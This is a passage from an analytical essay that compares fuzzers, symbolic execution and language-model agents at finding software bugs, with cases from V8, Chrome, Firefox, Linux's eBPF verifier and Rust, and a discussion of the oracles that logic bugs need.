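Big Sleep runs on V8 once a day, with a prompt to review the new commits and write a test case for any bug it finds. Fuzzilli runs continuously on many machines, and the first of them usually pick up a new change within a few hours. Fuzzilli therefore often starts testing a change before Big Sleep does, but Big Sleep can identify and read the changed lines.

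Both systems send their findings to ClusterFuzz, Google's software for managing fuzzers and the crashes they produce. ClusterFuzz does basic sorting and files the reports in Chrome's issue tracker. Because both systems search the same code and report to the same place, this comparison avoids the missing harnesses and outdated builds that complicated the SQLite case.

### From 757 reports to 82 vulnerabilities

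Groß counted the reports that each system filed from April to September 2026. The leader changes with each filter:

| Reports counted | Fuzzilli | Big Sleep |
|---|---|---|
| All reports | 316 | 441 |
| Reports classified as vulnerabilities | 178 | 95 |
| Actionable vulnerabilities | 37 | 45 |

The first row favours Big Sleep partly because the agent initially found many problems in how V8 was configured. For example, it found that V8's mechanism for blocking unsafe settings didn't work properly yet. These were real mistakes, but few had much effect on security. Counting only the reports that the tracker classifies as vulnerabilities removes many of these configuration problems and puts Fuzzilli well ahead.

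That lead is also misleading, because many of the 178 reports are duplicates. ClusterFuzz recognises duplicates by comparing crash signatures, but one bug can produce several signatures, as in FuzzingBrain-Bench. On 11 May, ClusterFuzz filed a Fuzzilli report and closed it later that day because the test case no longer caused a failure. Groß thinks it was probably a duplicate of another report with a slightly different signature, and that a fix made for the other report had resolved both.

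No developer ever worked on that report, but its final status didn't show this. Groß therefore counted a vulnerability as actionable only if nobody had marked its report as a duplicate or as intended behaviour, and at least one fix commit referred to the report. These conditions removed 141 of Fuzzilli's 178 reports (79%) and 50 of Big Sleep's 95 (53%).

The last row is the best measure of how many vulnerabilities each system contributed, but it probably undercounts what each found. If both systems report the same bug and a developer marks the second report as a duplicate, only the first system gets credit. The difference between 45 and 37 could also be chance, since two systems with the same underlying rate of discovery would often differ by eight or more in a total of 82. Groß calls the result roughly a tie.

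A tie with Fuzzilli is still a strong result for a general method. Fuzzilli's developers built its language and mutations specifically for JavaScript engines, whereas Big Sleep had already found bugs in databases and video software. The tie is weaker evidence that language models have overtaken fuzzing, since Fuzzilli kept finding vulnerabilities at a similar rate.

### Why the two overlap estimates differ

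Groß gives two estimates of the overlap. Based on the issue tracker, 25% of the specific bugs that the two systems reported were found by both. Dedicated experiments suggest that both could find roughly 60% of the vulnerabilities reported since 2023.

Groß says that the tracker method tends to underestimate the overlap. One likely reason is that developers fix some bugs before the second system can find them. Suppose that both systems could find every new bug in V8, that Big Sleep finds each one on its next daily run, and that developers fix it two days after the faulty change. If Fuzzilli takes a week on average to find a bug, it will find only about a quarter of them before developers fix them (1 − e<sup>−2/7</sup> ≈ 25%). The tracker would then show an overlap of 25% instead of the true 100%.

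Duplicates could lower the figure too. As the report from 11 May shows, two reports can concern the same bug without anyone linking them.

The experiments avoid this race, but they use older bugs. Developers may have improved Fuzzilli in response to some of them, and a model may have seen the fixes during training. Either would make the overlap higher for old bugs than for new ones. The true figure for new bugs could therefore be somewhere between the two estimates, and Groß doesn't choose between them. Under either estimate, a substantial share of the vulnerabilities could be found by only one approach, so Groß recommends using both.

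Language models also often find different flaws from one another. *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws* (Mitchell, 2026) reports a test in which the security company Echo gave three models the same tools and the same versions of three open-source projects. After Echo removed duplicates and false alarms, 121 potential issues remained. Only one was found by all three models, 20 were found by two, and each of the other 100 was found by just one.

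The other two models might have found some of those 100 issues on another run, because a model's output varies from run to run. Chrome's security team scans the same code several times for this reason, according to Help Net Security's *AI takes on a bigger role in finding Chrome vulnerabilities* (2026). Big Sleep and Fuzzilli may likewise have been able to find some of the bugs that only the other reported.

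### Other fuzzers and the question of cost

Another fuzzer may still find a bug that Fuzzilli can't. Fuzzilli found two vulnerabilities when Fratric ran it for several weeks on 100 cores against Internet Explorer's JavaScript engine. A second fuzzer, Jackalope, mutated scripts using a JavaScript grammar and reached similar coverage with similar computing power. It found one of the same vulnerabilities and, after about a week and a half, one in the JIT compiler that Fratric hadn't seen before.

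*BCFuzz Bytecode Driven Fuzzing for JavaScript Engines* describes a newer fuzzer that tries to exercise rarely used instructions. In 72 hours of testing on four engines, it found 1.67 times as many bugs as Fuzzilli. The 60% estimate applies only to Big Sleep and Fuzzilli, so the overlap between language models and all existing JavaScript fuzzers could be higher.

V8 is also only one program, and unlike most projects, it has a fuzzer designed specifically for it, so an agent might have a larger advantage elsewhere. But V8's bugs are complicated, which may also suit an agent that can read the code. The study covers newly added code, which neither system has had years to search, so it doesn't show which would find more of the bugs that have survived in older code.

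Groß also does not compare costs. Google has put some work into making ClusterFuzz more efficient but has not done the same for Big Sleep, and it has not tuned either system to minimise the cost per bug. The original Fuzzilli experiments give a very rough idea of what fuzzing costs. They used 500 cores for six months, or 250 core-years, which would cost about $88,000 at 4 cents per core-hour, or $5,200 for each of the 17 vulnerabilities. Those engines had not been fuzzed with Fuzzilli before, so finding a vulnerability in today's V8 may well cost more. There is no similar figure for Big Sleep, so the two systems could differ greatly in cost even though they tied on vulnerabilities.

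### A 13-year-old bug in Chrome

Google has also used language models on the rest of Chrome. In early 2026 its security team built a separate agent system around its Gemini models. The team later added a knowledge base of Chrome's full history of code changes and previously disclosed vulnerabilities. A second agent, the critic, reads developer-written files that describe which parts of the program should trust which data.

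One bug found early on had been in Chrome for more than 13 years. Chrome handles the contents of web pages in a sandboxed process called the renderer, which can't read the computer's files directly. According to Google, an attacker who had already taken over the renderer could use the bug to trick the main browser process into reading local files. SecurityWeek traces the bug to insufficient data checks in the code that handles navigation between pages.

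A fuzzer could have missed this bug for two reasons. Its harness would have to imitate a compromised renderer, since an uncompromised one may never send the bad data. Even then, a sanitizer might not report the bug, because reading a forbidden file doesn't have to corrupt memory. The bug's age suggests that it stayed hidden as much because fuzzers had no rule to flag such a read as because their search was weak.

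Chrome 149 and 150 fixed 1,072 security bugs, more than the previous 23 releases combined, according to *Google AI Supercharges Chrome Security, Fixing 1,072 Bugs* (Paganini, 2026). This count of fixes is of little use for assessing fuzzing because it doesn't separate the bugs that agents found from those that fuzzers or outside researchers reported. Outside reports had also risen sharply, and by March 2026 Chrome had already received more of them than in all of 2025.

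### Firefox's backlog

Mozilla gives a clearer breakdown for Firefox, where Anthropic used Claude to search the JavaScript engine and then the rest of the browser. *Mozilla's Hardening Firefox with Anthropic’s Red Team* reports that the search led to 22 CVEs and 90 other bugs. Some of the less serious bugs were assertion failures, which overlapped with what fuzzers usually find. Others were logic errors of types that Mozilla's fuzzers had not found.

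Mozilla then built its own system on top of its fuzzing infrastructure. It gives an agent one file to examine, tells it that the code contains a bug, and asks it to build a test case. Mozilla had tried having older models read code without running anything, but they raised too many false alarms. In April 2026, its releases fixed 423 security bugs, and *Mozilla's Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview (2026)* lists where they came from:

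| Source | Bugs fixed in April |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, fixed in Firefox 150 | 271 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, fixed in other releases | About 37 |
| Other models in the same system | About 37 |
| Fuzzing and other internal techniques | About 37 |
| Reports from outside Mozilla | 41 |

In Firefox, the models account for about 82% of the total and fuzzing for at most 9%. On V8, where Big Sleep and Fuzzilli searched new code side by side, the split was almost even. Much of the difference is probably due to Firefox's backlog. Fuzzers had spent years removing the bugs they could find, while capable agents were searching much of the code for the first time.

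Fuzzing and other internal techniques were still finding bugs. They contributed roughly 37 security bugs in April, more than the total of about 20 to 30 that Mozilla fixed from all sources in a typical month of 2025. The models' finds therefore seem to have added to the older tools' usual output.

Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 bugs in Firefox 150 as high severity. It bases that rating on symptoms such as an AddressSanitizer report of a use of freed memory, and doesn't require a working exploit. A fuzzer could therefore probably have detected most of those bugs if it had triggered them.

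Mozilla published short descriptions of 12 of the bugs, including these five. It comments on fuzzing for only some of them, so the obstacles are partly inferences from the descriptions.

| Bug | Likely obstacle for a fuzzer |
|---|---|
| Reading past a buffer while handling a reply from a DNS server, which looks up website addresses | The harness has to imitate a malicious server |
| Using freed memory after someone chooses a colour | The harness has to imitate the person's choice |
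| A 15-year-old bug in the `<legend>` element, a caption for part of a form | Several distant parts of the browser must reach unusual states together |
| An overflow in a table with more than 65,535 rows | Coverage barely rewards adding more rows |
| Letting the sandboxed process choose an image for the main process to decode | Nothing fails unless the image decoder also has a bug |

The table overflow closely resembles FFmpeg's slice bug. Firefox normally limits how many rows a table cell can span, but a value of 0 makes the cell span all the remaining rows. This bypassed the limit, and the number of rows became too large for a 16-bit field. Mozilla says that fuzzers had missed the bug for years. The test case was extremely small, so a limit on file size can't explain why they missed it, though it might explain why fuzzers missed the FFmpeg bug.

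Another of the 12 bugs was in Firefox's JIT compiler, which makes it closer to the V8 comparison. A faulty equality check made the compiler skip setting up a WebAssembly object that the program still needed. WebAssembly is a compact code format that browsers run alongside JavaScript. Mozilla's staff and outside researchers had fuzzed the affected code extensively, so the fuzzers probably ran it many times without triggering the bug.

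Even so, a different fuzzer might have found it. *Fuzzing JavaScript Engines by Fusing JavaScript and WebAssembly (2026)* argues that existing fuzzers had neglected the interaction between the two languages. Its fuzzer, Mad-Eye, found 21 previously unknown bugs across the engines of Chrome, Firefox and Safari.

Mozilla sees the largest advantage for language models in sandbox escapes, like the 13-year-old bug in Chrome. It calls these bugs notoriously difficult to find with fuzzing. Mozilla has had some success with new fuzzing techniques, but says that AI covers this part of the browser much more thoroughly. The agent may rewrite Firefox's source code to imitate an attacker who already controls the sandboxed process, as long as the altered code runs only inside the sandbox.

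## Logic bugs that cause no crash

Some of the browser bugs that language models found broke a rule about access without corrupting memory. Missing permission checks on websites are a simpler case of the same problem. In this example, an accounting website shows a customer an invoice:

```python
def show_invoice(user, invoice_id):
    require_login(user)
    invoice = database.find(invoice_id)
    return render(invoice)
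```

The function checks that the visitor has logged in, looks up the invoice and displays it. It doesn't check that the invoice belongs to the visitor, so any customer can read other customers' invoices. Security testers call this flaw an insecure direct object reference (IDOR).

One ordinary request runs every line of the function. A fuzzer with two test accounts, each owning half the invoices, would trigger the bug on about half its requests, but every response would be a normal page. As with the rule about slots below 100 in `parse`, neither a sanitizer nor a symbolic executor can detect the violation, because nobody has specified the rule for either tool.

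If a tester added a rule that one user's page must never contain another user's invoice, the same fuzzer would report the bug within a few requests. But the site may let accountants see their clients' invoices, and only someone who knows the business can say which exceptions the rule needs.

Hellerstein's *No Room for Bugs* (2026) separates universal properties, which every program should have, from properties specific to one program, such as a voting system's rule that each person votes only once. Sanitizers check universal properties such as memory safety. Logic bugs mostly violate program-specific rules, which Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) describes as implicit. Testers have found many logic bugs automatically for years by giving a fuzzer a rule to check, so a logic bug found by a language model does not necessarily show a new capability.

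### Checking one program against another

Some rules are easy to check because a second program already computes the right answer. A JavaScript engine can run the same code in its interpreter or through its JIT compiler, and both should produce the same values. If the compiler gets a calculation wrong, the script may continue with the wrong number, so a fuzzer that detects only crashes will miss the mistake.

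Jit-Picker, which Bernhard, Scharnowski and colleagues presented in *JIT-Picking* (2022), builds on Fuzzilli and runs each generated program with and without the compiler. It adds code that records the values of variables, and reports a bug if the two records differ. It found 32 previously unknown bugs. However, the added code can prevent some optimisations the fuzzer is supposed to test. In *Dumpling* (2025), Wachter, Gremminger and colleagues avoided this by recording the values inside the engine. Their fuzzer found eight new bugs in V8, where earlier differential fuzzers had struggled.

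A Rust library for regular expressions, which are patterns for searching text, had a bug that made it return the wrong match. One pattern was for either any character followed by "abb" or a single "b". The first match in the text "zabb" should have been the whole text, but the library returned only "b". A general-purpose fuzzer had missed the bug because it had no oracle, meaning a source of correct answers to compare with the library's output.

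matklad (2026), in *Finding Bugs*, describes writing a small fuzzer for the same version of the library. It found a different bug first and then this one. matklad knew about the target in advance, which makes the result weak evidence about what a fuzzer would find unprompted, but the other bug was a surprise.

Differential testing works less well when two programs may legitimately disagree. C leaves the results of some operations undefined, and compilers take advantage of this in different ways. In *Looking for Missed Alarm Bugs in a Formal Verification Tool*, Regehr and Livinskii explain that random tests of compilers therefore need programs without undefined behaviour. The generator YARPGen guarantees that its programs have none, and testers have used it to find many compiler bugs.

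Language models can find compiler bugs too. Lebar (2026), in *finding miscompiles for fun not profit*, describes spending more than $10,000 in one afternoon on AI agents that searched the LLVM compiler's code. The agents found hundreds of plausible bugs, including many cases where the compiler produced a program that behaved incorrectly. Plausible bugs still need checking, and some of these were of low severity.

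### Checking a program against itself

Metamorphic testing needs no second program for comparison. The tester changes an input in a way that should have a predictable effect on the output, then checks for that effect. SQLancer, a database testing tool, relies heavily on this idea.

In one of its methods, SQLancer takes a query and splits it into three. Suppose a table lists five people, and Dev's age is missing:

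| Query | Correct result |
|---|---|
| Everyone | Ana, Ben, Caro, Dev, Eli |
| People over 40 | Caro, Eli |
| People not over 40 | Ana, Ben |
| People for whom "over 40" is unknown | Dev |

Combined, the last three results must contain exactly the same rows as the first. If the database omits Ben or returns Caro twice, it has a bug, and SQLancer can detect this without knowing anybody's age. Because the relation holds for any condition, the tool can generate complicated conditions at random. *Finding Bugs in Database Systems via Query Partitioning* (Rigger and Su, 2020) reports that this method found 175 bugs in databases including SQLite and MySQL. Seventy-seven were logic bugs, and the rest caused crashes or unexpected errors.

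Property-based testing is more general. *Bug Finding Considered Harmful?* (Keles, 2026) defines a property as a general fact about a program, such as that adding two numbers gives the same result in either order. The developer writes the property as a function that returns true or false, and the tool tries random inputs to find one that makes the function return false. For a compression library, a natural property is that decompressing a compressed file gives back the original.

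Writing the properties may take a lot of work, even though running the tests takes little. In *Experiences with QuickCheck* (2016), Hughes describes testing car software from six suppliers for Volvo. The team turned about 3,000 pages of specifications into 20,000 lines of test code and found around 200 problems, about half of them in the standard itself.

These tools can easily find logic bugs only in programs whose output can be checked independently. The check may come from another implementation, a mathematical relation, a reversible operation or a precise standard. Compilers, databases, file formats and numerical libraries often have such a check. Website permissions, refund policies and company approval processes usually don't, because the correct behaviour depends on what their owners want.

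Many security rules fall between these extremes. Browsers, for example, are supposed to keep data from different websites in separate processes, and the same rule applies to every page. *How To Fuzz for Logic Bugs?* (Drescher, 2026) uses bypasses of this separation as a case study in building oracles for fuzzers. Once someone has worked out how to detect a violation, the fuzzer can use that check on millions of pages.

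### Anthropic's test on 21 old bugs

In December 2026 Anthropic published a comparison of four ways to find logic bugs with a language model. *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes it in detail. The benchmark contained 21 bugs that developers had already fixed: nine from SQLite, eight from the image library image-png, and four from the compression libraries zstd (three) and Brotli (one). Their disclosure dates ranged from 2016 to 2026.

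The four methods used the model in different ways:

- In agentic code review, the model read the code, formed hypotheses about possible bugs and tested them.
- In informal correctness proofs, the model tried to prove that the code kept an invariant. A step that it couldn't justify pointed to a possible bug. No proof checker verified the argument, unlike in Anthropic's work on OSS-Fuzz harnesses.
- In model-driven symbolic execution, the model worked with a symbolic execution engine.
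- In model-assisted fuzzing, the model supplied the checks and a fuzzer searched for inputs that violated them.

The model received the faulty source code but not the fix. In the blind trials, it had to infer the broken invariant from the code. In the informed trials, the researchers told it the invariant. They ran each method three times per bug and counted a bug as found if any run succeeded. These are the results for Claude Mythos 5:

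| Method | Found without the invariant | Found with the invariant |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic code review | 11 | 20 |
| Informal correctness proofs | 8 | 21 |
| Model-driven symbolic execution | 0 | 13 |
| Model-assisted fuzzing | 0 | 1 |

*Linux, к твоему контролёру есть вопросы* (Antipov, 2026) gives the same scores for the informed trials. But the 13 finds credited to symbolic execution are weak evidence of what the engine can do. According to Pogorelec, the model found those bugs while reading the source code, and the engine confirmed only two of them.

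To score, the model had to submit an input for which the faulty and repaired versions of the program gave different results. This is an objective test for bugs that cause no crash, but it requires a repaired version. The researchers assumed that a successful input reflected correct reasoning, although the model could submit up to 1,000 inputs per run and could in principle have scored by luck. Luck probably played only a small part, because fuzzing and symbolic execution found nothing in the blind trials.

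### What the jump to 21 means

When given the invariants, Mythos 5 found all 21 bugs by informal proof instead of eight, so it could understand the code well enough to find every bug. In the blind trials, it often either did not know the relevant invariant or had no reason to check that one over the many others a library must maintain.

Those two obstacles are hard to separate because an invariant also suggests where to look. Suppose an image decoded in pieces must have the same pixels as one decoded all at once. A model that knows this rule can skip most of the library and go straight to the code for partial decoding. Researchers could measure this effect by giving the model a long list of correct invariants, only one of which the code breaks. If the model still found nearly all the bugs, the main difficulty would be knowing the rules.

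Even with the invariants, fuzzing found one bug in 21, so the lack of an oracle may not be fuzzers' only limitation. Either the model turned the invariants into poor checks, or the fuzzer didn't generate the right inputs. The ownership bug in `show_invoice` is different because almost any request can trigger it.

The 5% result also doesn't establish an upper limit on the share of logic bugs fuzzing can find, because none of the four methods was a specialised tool such as SQLancer, which had already found many logic bugs in SQLite without a language model. A fairer baseline would run SQLancer on the nine SQLite bugs and a differential fuzzer on the image and compression libraries, with as much computing time as the model's budget would buy.

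The benchmark has only 21 bugs, and 17 of them come from two projects. The three-bug difference between code review and proofs in the blind trials could easily be due to chance. None of the four projects controls which customers may see which records, so the results may not carry over to permission bugs.

Newer models did better at blind code review. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one bug, Opus 4.5 found five and Mythos 5.2 found 15. Antipov adds that Opus 5.5 found 13 and that newer models have memorized some of the old bugs. Part of the improvement may therefore come from training data that described the bugs.

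Memorization is less of a concern for bugs outside the benchmark. The models and methods together found 316 of these while searching the old versions. Developers already knew about or had fixed 189 of them, and Anthropic is reporting the remaining 127. A model that missed its assigned bug may therefore have found several others without getting credit for them. These totals don't give a false-alarm rate because they exclude reports that the researchers rejected.

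### New bugs in Linux, Rust and macOS

*Claude Found a Seven-Year Bug in the Rust Compiler* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic also applied the methods to current software, using informal proofs to find more than 100 bugs in Linux's eBPF verifier. eBPF lets users load small programs into the kernel, and the verifier must reject any program that could access memory it shouldn't. A verifier that accepts an unsafe program has a logic bug, even though it doesn't crash.

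One of these bugs, CVE-2026-98041, dated from 2020 and could let a local user gain extra privileges. Antipov traces it to a rule about null pointers, which have the value zero. If the verifier has established that a pointer isn't null, it can assume that the pointer doesn't equal zero and ignore the code that would run if it did. But the verifier also applied this rule to comparisons of only 32 bits. A non-null 64-bit pointer can have all zeros in its lower 32 bits, so the ignored code could run. Linux's developers have fixed the bug.

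Older automation can also find bugs like this. *Validating the eBPF Verifier via State Embedding* (Sun and Su, 2024) describes an oracle for the same verifier. The oracle runs a program that the verifier has accepted, records the values it produces, and then adds checks to the program to test whether the verifier treats those values as possible. If the verifier rules out a value that occurred, its analysis is wrong. This method found 15 new logic bugs in a month, two of them exploitable. The model found many more, but Sun and Su had already worked on the verifier, and nobody has compared the two methods on the same version at equal cost.

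Similarly, the Rust compiler should reject any program that could use freed memory, unless the programmer has marked the code as unsafe. Claude found several dozen ways to break the compiler's guarantees, including a five-line program that keeps a reference to part of an array after the array's contents have been freed. The compiler accepts this program because it doesn't connect the two operations.

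Faisal reports that developers traced the fault to a change in April 2019 and hadn't yet fixed it on 3 December 2026. Anthropic regards these finds as bugs, not security vulnerabilities in the usual sense. Miri, an existing tool that checks Rust programs as they run, detects the use of freed memory in the five-line program. An oracle was therefore available, and the hard part was finding a program that the compiler should have rejected. About 178 similar problems were already open in Rust's issue tracker, so people had been finding them without Claude.

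Two other finds involved a gap between checking something and using it. In macOS, a flaw in a helper program for the Finder, the file manager, could give any local user full control of the computer. Apple attributed it to a race condition, a bug that depends on the timing of events. In Caliptra, an open-source design for the part of a chip that verifies firmware, a compromised component could replace the firmware after the check but before the chip loaded it. Memory protection doesn't help in either case, because each operation is valid by itself.

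### Rules inferred from the code

If knowing the rule is the main difficulty, a tool that could infer the rules would remove much of it. Researchers tried this long before language models. *Bugs as Deviant Behavior* (Engler, Chen and colleagues, 2001) describes tools that inferred rules from what programmers usually did and reported the exceptions. If 19 functions on the accounting website check an invoice's owner and `show_invoice` doesn't, such a tool would report `show_invoice` as a possible bug. The tools found hundreds of bugs in systems including Linux and OpenBSD.

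Son, McKinley and Shmatikov applied a similar idea to security rules in *RoleCast* (2011). Their static analyser grouped the parts of a web application by the type of user they served, then looked for places where a group's usual permission check was missing. It found 13 unreported vulnerabilities in 11 applications, with three false alarms. Automated tools could therefore find even some missing permission checks, provided that the developers had got the check right elsewhere. This method cannot detect a missing ownership check if no function on the website checks the owner.

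A language model can also use names, comments and documentation. A field called `owner` suggests a rule even if no code ever reads it. Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos* (2026) measures how well this works for missing ownership checks like the one in `show_invoice`. The benchmark contains 144 real flaws in four codebases, all confirmed by people. Semgrep sells a competing product, so I have left it out of this table:

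| Model | Share of the 144 flaws found | Share of reports that were correct | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 38.2% | 76.5% | $22.23 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 34.5% | 78.8% | $3.35 |
| GLM 5.2 | 16.0% | 82.6% | $4.29 |
| Claude Mythos | 13.9% | 80.0% | Not reported |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 6.7% | 88.9% | $0.17 |

Even the best of these models missed more than 60% of the flaws. Mythos's low score is hard to interpret because Semgrep could run it only inside Anthropic's security product, which looks for many kinds of bug, and Semgrep graded its answers differently. The software around the model also made a large difference, with GPT-5.6 Sol finding 6.5 times as many flaws in the best of three set-ups as in the worst. The results don't suggest that models have solved the problem of unwritten rules, but a fuzzer without an ownership rule would have reported none of these flaws.

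A model can also turn its guess about a rule into a test. *LLM-Based Invariant Testing for Software Functional Bugs* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) presents LISA, which does this for C and C++ libraries. LISA has a model write sequences of calls to a library, then insert invariants between groups of calls. After a call to a compression library, for instance, the number of bytes used plus the number remaining should equal the size of the input. Such an invariant is easier to get right than a prediction of the exact output.

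In three-hour runs on seven libraries, LISA's tests covered an average of 45% of lines, compared with 38% for OSS-Fuzz's harnesses. OSS-Fuzz did better on SQLite and the image library libpng. Coverage matters less here than the oracle, because ordinary harnesses can't detect a wrong result that causes no crash. In a separate test, Yang, He and colleagues put 25 previously fixed, non-crashing bugs back into five libraries. LISA found nine more of them than CITYWALK, another system that writes tests with a language model.

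Finding unknown bugs is harder because there is no repaired library to check an invariant against, as there was for old bugs. When an invariant fails, LISA prompts the model to correct, weaken or remove it, and reports a possible bug only if the failure persists after five attempts. This removes mistaken invariants, but it could also remove a correct one that has just exposed a bug. LISA also needs people to prepare its rules. Two people spent about five minutes per function on this, which would come to 24 hours for SQLite's 289 functions.

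Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, automated more of the work for Python. Their agent reads a module and its documentation, infers properties, writes the tests and runs them. When a test fails, the agent considers whether the code or the property is wrong. The companion article, *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing*, lists NumPy, SciPy and Pandas among the packages with bugs. In NumPy, a function that draws random numbers from a distribution with only positive values sometimes returned negative ones. Random testing could find this bug once the agent had stated that the results must be positive.

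The same division of labour can work for bugs that depend on the order of events. *An AI wrote its own TLA+ invariant* (2026) describes an AI model that wrote a rule for etcd, a database that distributed systems use to share settings. A model checker, which systematically explores possible orders of events, then found a sequence that broke the rule and exposed an unfixed bug. The experiment's author acknowledged that the prompts told the AI model to look for bugs and that it had seen etcd's code in training.

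### Reports that no crash can confirm

When a model reports a buffer overflow, AddressSanitizer can usually show within seconds whether the report is right. For a logic bug, a test can show that the program behaves as the model claims, but not that the behaviour is wrong. For example, a test can show that one customer can open another's invoice, but this may be intended if the two agreed to share it.

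False alarms are a serious problem because most code is correct. Suppose a model examines 10,000 functions, 20 of which contain a logic bug. If it finds 18 of the 20 and wrongly flags 2% of the other functions, or about 200, only about 8% of its reports are correct. Schneier on Security cites research in which models detected nearly every real bug but also reported plausible bugs in code that developers had already fixed.

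Running a test removes only some of these errors. Maaz and colleagues reviewed a sample of their agent's reports by hand and judged 56% to be valid bugs, but considered only 32% worth reporting to developers. Among the 21 reports that scored highest on a ranking they developed, 86% were valid. The ranking helps people decide which reports to check first, but they still need to check them.

The Rust findings went through a similar process. According to Faisal, Anthropic's Nicholas Carlini, who isn't a Rust expert, asked experienced Rust developers to verify the five-line program before reporting it. Other candidates are still being held for review to avoid flooding the project with poor reports.

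Correct reports can also burden maintainers. Keles filed more than 500 bug reports in a month, after personally checking as many as possible, and wondered how much the bugs mattered if billions of people had never run into them. A fuzzer with a good oracle creates the same problem. With a logic bug, the maintainer may also have to decide what the program was supposed to do.

### How far each method reaches

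Fuzzers often have an oracle that can detect integer errors before they cause damage. *Agentic Fuzzing* gives an example from V8, where a compiler stored the number of inputs to an operation in 16 bits. A program could combine two tables of 33,000 branches each, and the compiler would store the total of 66,000 as 464. Debug builds had an assertion against this, so a fuzzer could have detected the bug, but generating a program with such large tables was difficult. *Agentic Fuzzing* reports that its agent, which started from descriptions of old bugs, found 40 bugs in V8 in about a month, including three duplicates.

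Races can stay hidden even when a detector exists. ThreadSanitizer reports two threads that access the same memory without coordination, but only if a test runs both accesses. Antithesis, a software-testing company, discusses a race that had been in SQLite since 2010. SQLite's developers could never reproduce it in normal use and had to add test code that forced the right timing. ThreadSanitizer also can't detect races over files, like the one in macOS.

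Injection bugs, in which untrusted input becomes part of a command, have better oracles. Jazzer, a Java fuzzer, checks the commands a program sends to its database and reports an error if the fuzzer's input has made one syntactically invalid. The developer doesn't need to write a rule for each program.

Cryptographic code is harder to classify. Comparing two libraries will reveal that one encrypts a message incorrectly, but it won't reveal a predictable key if the encryption is otherwise correct, because both libraries will agree. Disabled protections can be similarly hard to detect, because the program may appear to work normally without them. *Claude Finds 493 Security Issues in Open-Source Code* (Ticong, 2026) includes silently disabled protections among the issues Claude found in 25 projects.

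Specification errors give a tool the least to check against, because the program does exactly what its specification requires. Volvo's tests exposed faults in a standard partly because people had to turn the standard's text into precise properties. A model may detect that a rule conflicts with its apparent purpose, but whoever is responsible for the rule has to decide whether to change it.

The ratings in this table are judgements based on the cases above and on how the tools work, since no study has tested all three methods on every class.

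| Bug class | Available oracle | Fuzzers | Symbolic executors | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory safety | Sanitizers | Strong if a harness reaches the code and coverage guides the search | Strong on small programs, but limited by path explosion | Strong, and a sanitizer can confirm the find |
| Integer and state errors | Assertions and some sanitizers | Good for simple cases, weak when a counter must reach a very large value | Good at arithmetic, weak on long loops | Often strong, but can trust a check that only looks sound |
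| Races | ThreadSanitizer for shared memory, but often none for files or devices | Depends on hitting the right timing | Weak, because the possible orders of events multiply the paths | Can spot a gap between check and use, but may struggle to reproduce it |
| Injection | Detectors for common kinds of command | Good with a suitable detector | Limited by complicated text processing | Promising, and a detector can confirm the find |
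| Authorization | None until somebody states who may do what | Can trigger the bug easily but can't recognise it without the rule | Can check a stated rule but can't supply it | Partial: 7% to 38% of known flaws for the models in the Semgrep table |
| Cryptographic misuse | Another library for wrong results, usually none for unsafe choices | Good at finding wrong results, weak on unsafe choices | Can check small pieces of code against a stated rule | Can compare code with documented advice, but little evidence on accuracy |
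| Specification errors | None in the program itself | Can expose disagreements between implementations | Can expose contradictions between formal rules | Can suggest that a rule defeats its purpose, but a person must decide |

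## What the cases have in common and where they differ

A bug's age is a poor guide to why fuzzers missed it. CVE-2024-9143, a bug in OpenSSL's elliptic-curve code, survived for about two decades, but fuzzers needed only a new harness to find it. A fuzzer without the right rule, on the other hand, will miss a permission flaw written yesterday. The table sorts the main cases by what stopped the existing tools. "State not reached" means that fuzzers probably ran the faulty code but had little to guide them towards the triggering input. "Not enough search" means that the same fuzzers, with the same harnesses, would probably have found the bug given more time.

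| Main obstacle | Case | What stood in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Code not run | SQLite's `generate_series` bug | The OSS-Fuzz build left out the extension |
| Code not run | OpenSSL's CVE-2024-9143 | No harness passed its own polynomials to the low-level functions |
| Code not run | Probably most of FuzzAgent's 102 bugs | The existing harnesses reached fewer branches |
| Code not run (probably) | OpenBSD's SACK bug | No known fuzzer sent the kernel malformed acknowledgements |
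| Code not run (probably) | PHP's memory-limit bug | The harnesses replaced the allocator that contained the faulty jump |
| State not reached | FFmpeg's slice bug | Coverage gives no reward for going from 128 slices to 65,536 |
| State not reached | Firefox's table overflow | Coverage barely rewards extra rows |
| State not reached | Bugs that blocked Claude's proofs | The harnesses existed, but the fuzzers never produced the right input |
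| No oracle | Chrome's 13-year-old file-reading bug | Reading a forbidden file need not corrupt memory |
| No oracle | Bugs in Linux's eBPF verifier | Accepting an unsafe program causes no crash |
| No oracle | The 21 logic bugs in Anthropic's test | The programs gave wrong results without failing |
| No oracle | Missing ownership checks on websites | Nobody had told the tools who may see what |
| Not enough search | 32 of the 54 planted bugs that DARPA's finalists found | Ordinary fuzzers found them within six hours |
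| Not enough search | Some of Big Sleep's bugs in V8 | Developers may have fixed them before Fuzzilli got there |

Some bugs had a second obstacle, so removing the first was not enough for fuzzing to find them. AFL ran for 150 CPU-hours on a build that contained the SQLite bug and still missed it, and fuzzing found only one of the 21 logic bugs even when the model had the rule each bug violated.

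When no harness ran the faulty code, an AI's discovery of the bug mostly shows that the project had a gap in its testing. It makes sense to fix the bug and add a harness for that code, since a fuzzer may then find similar bugs nearby.

The FFmpeg and Firefox bugs are better evidence that models search differently from fuzzers, because running the same fuzzers for longer probably wouldn't have found them. It would be especially informative to compare models with a fuzzer that rewards larger counts, giving both the same budget.

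A missing oracle is sometimes easy to fix. *Investigating Metamorphic Fuzz Oracle Enhancement via Large Language Models* (2026) examined 1,068 OSS-Fuzz harnesses and found that 81.1% had no functional oracle, meaning no check that the library's output was correct, so they could detect little beyond crashes and similar failures. Many of the libraries they test have outputs that a harness could check. The paper's tool uses a language model to write such checks, but these checks can raise false alarms even after several rounds of validation.

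If a fuzzer would have found the same bug with more time, the model's contribution is speed. Finding a bug before release instead of a month afterwards can matter a great deal to users, but it isn't evidence of a new capability.

### Three baselines

Whether a find counts as AI-added depends on what one compares it with. There are at least three reasonable choices:

- The deployed baseline is what people's existing tools had actually found.
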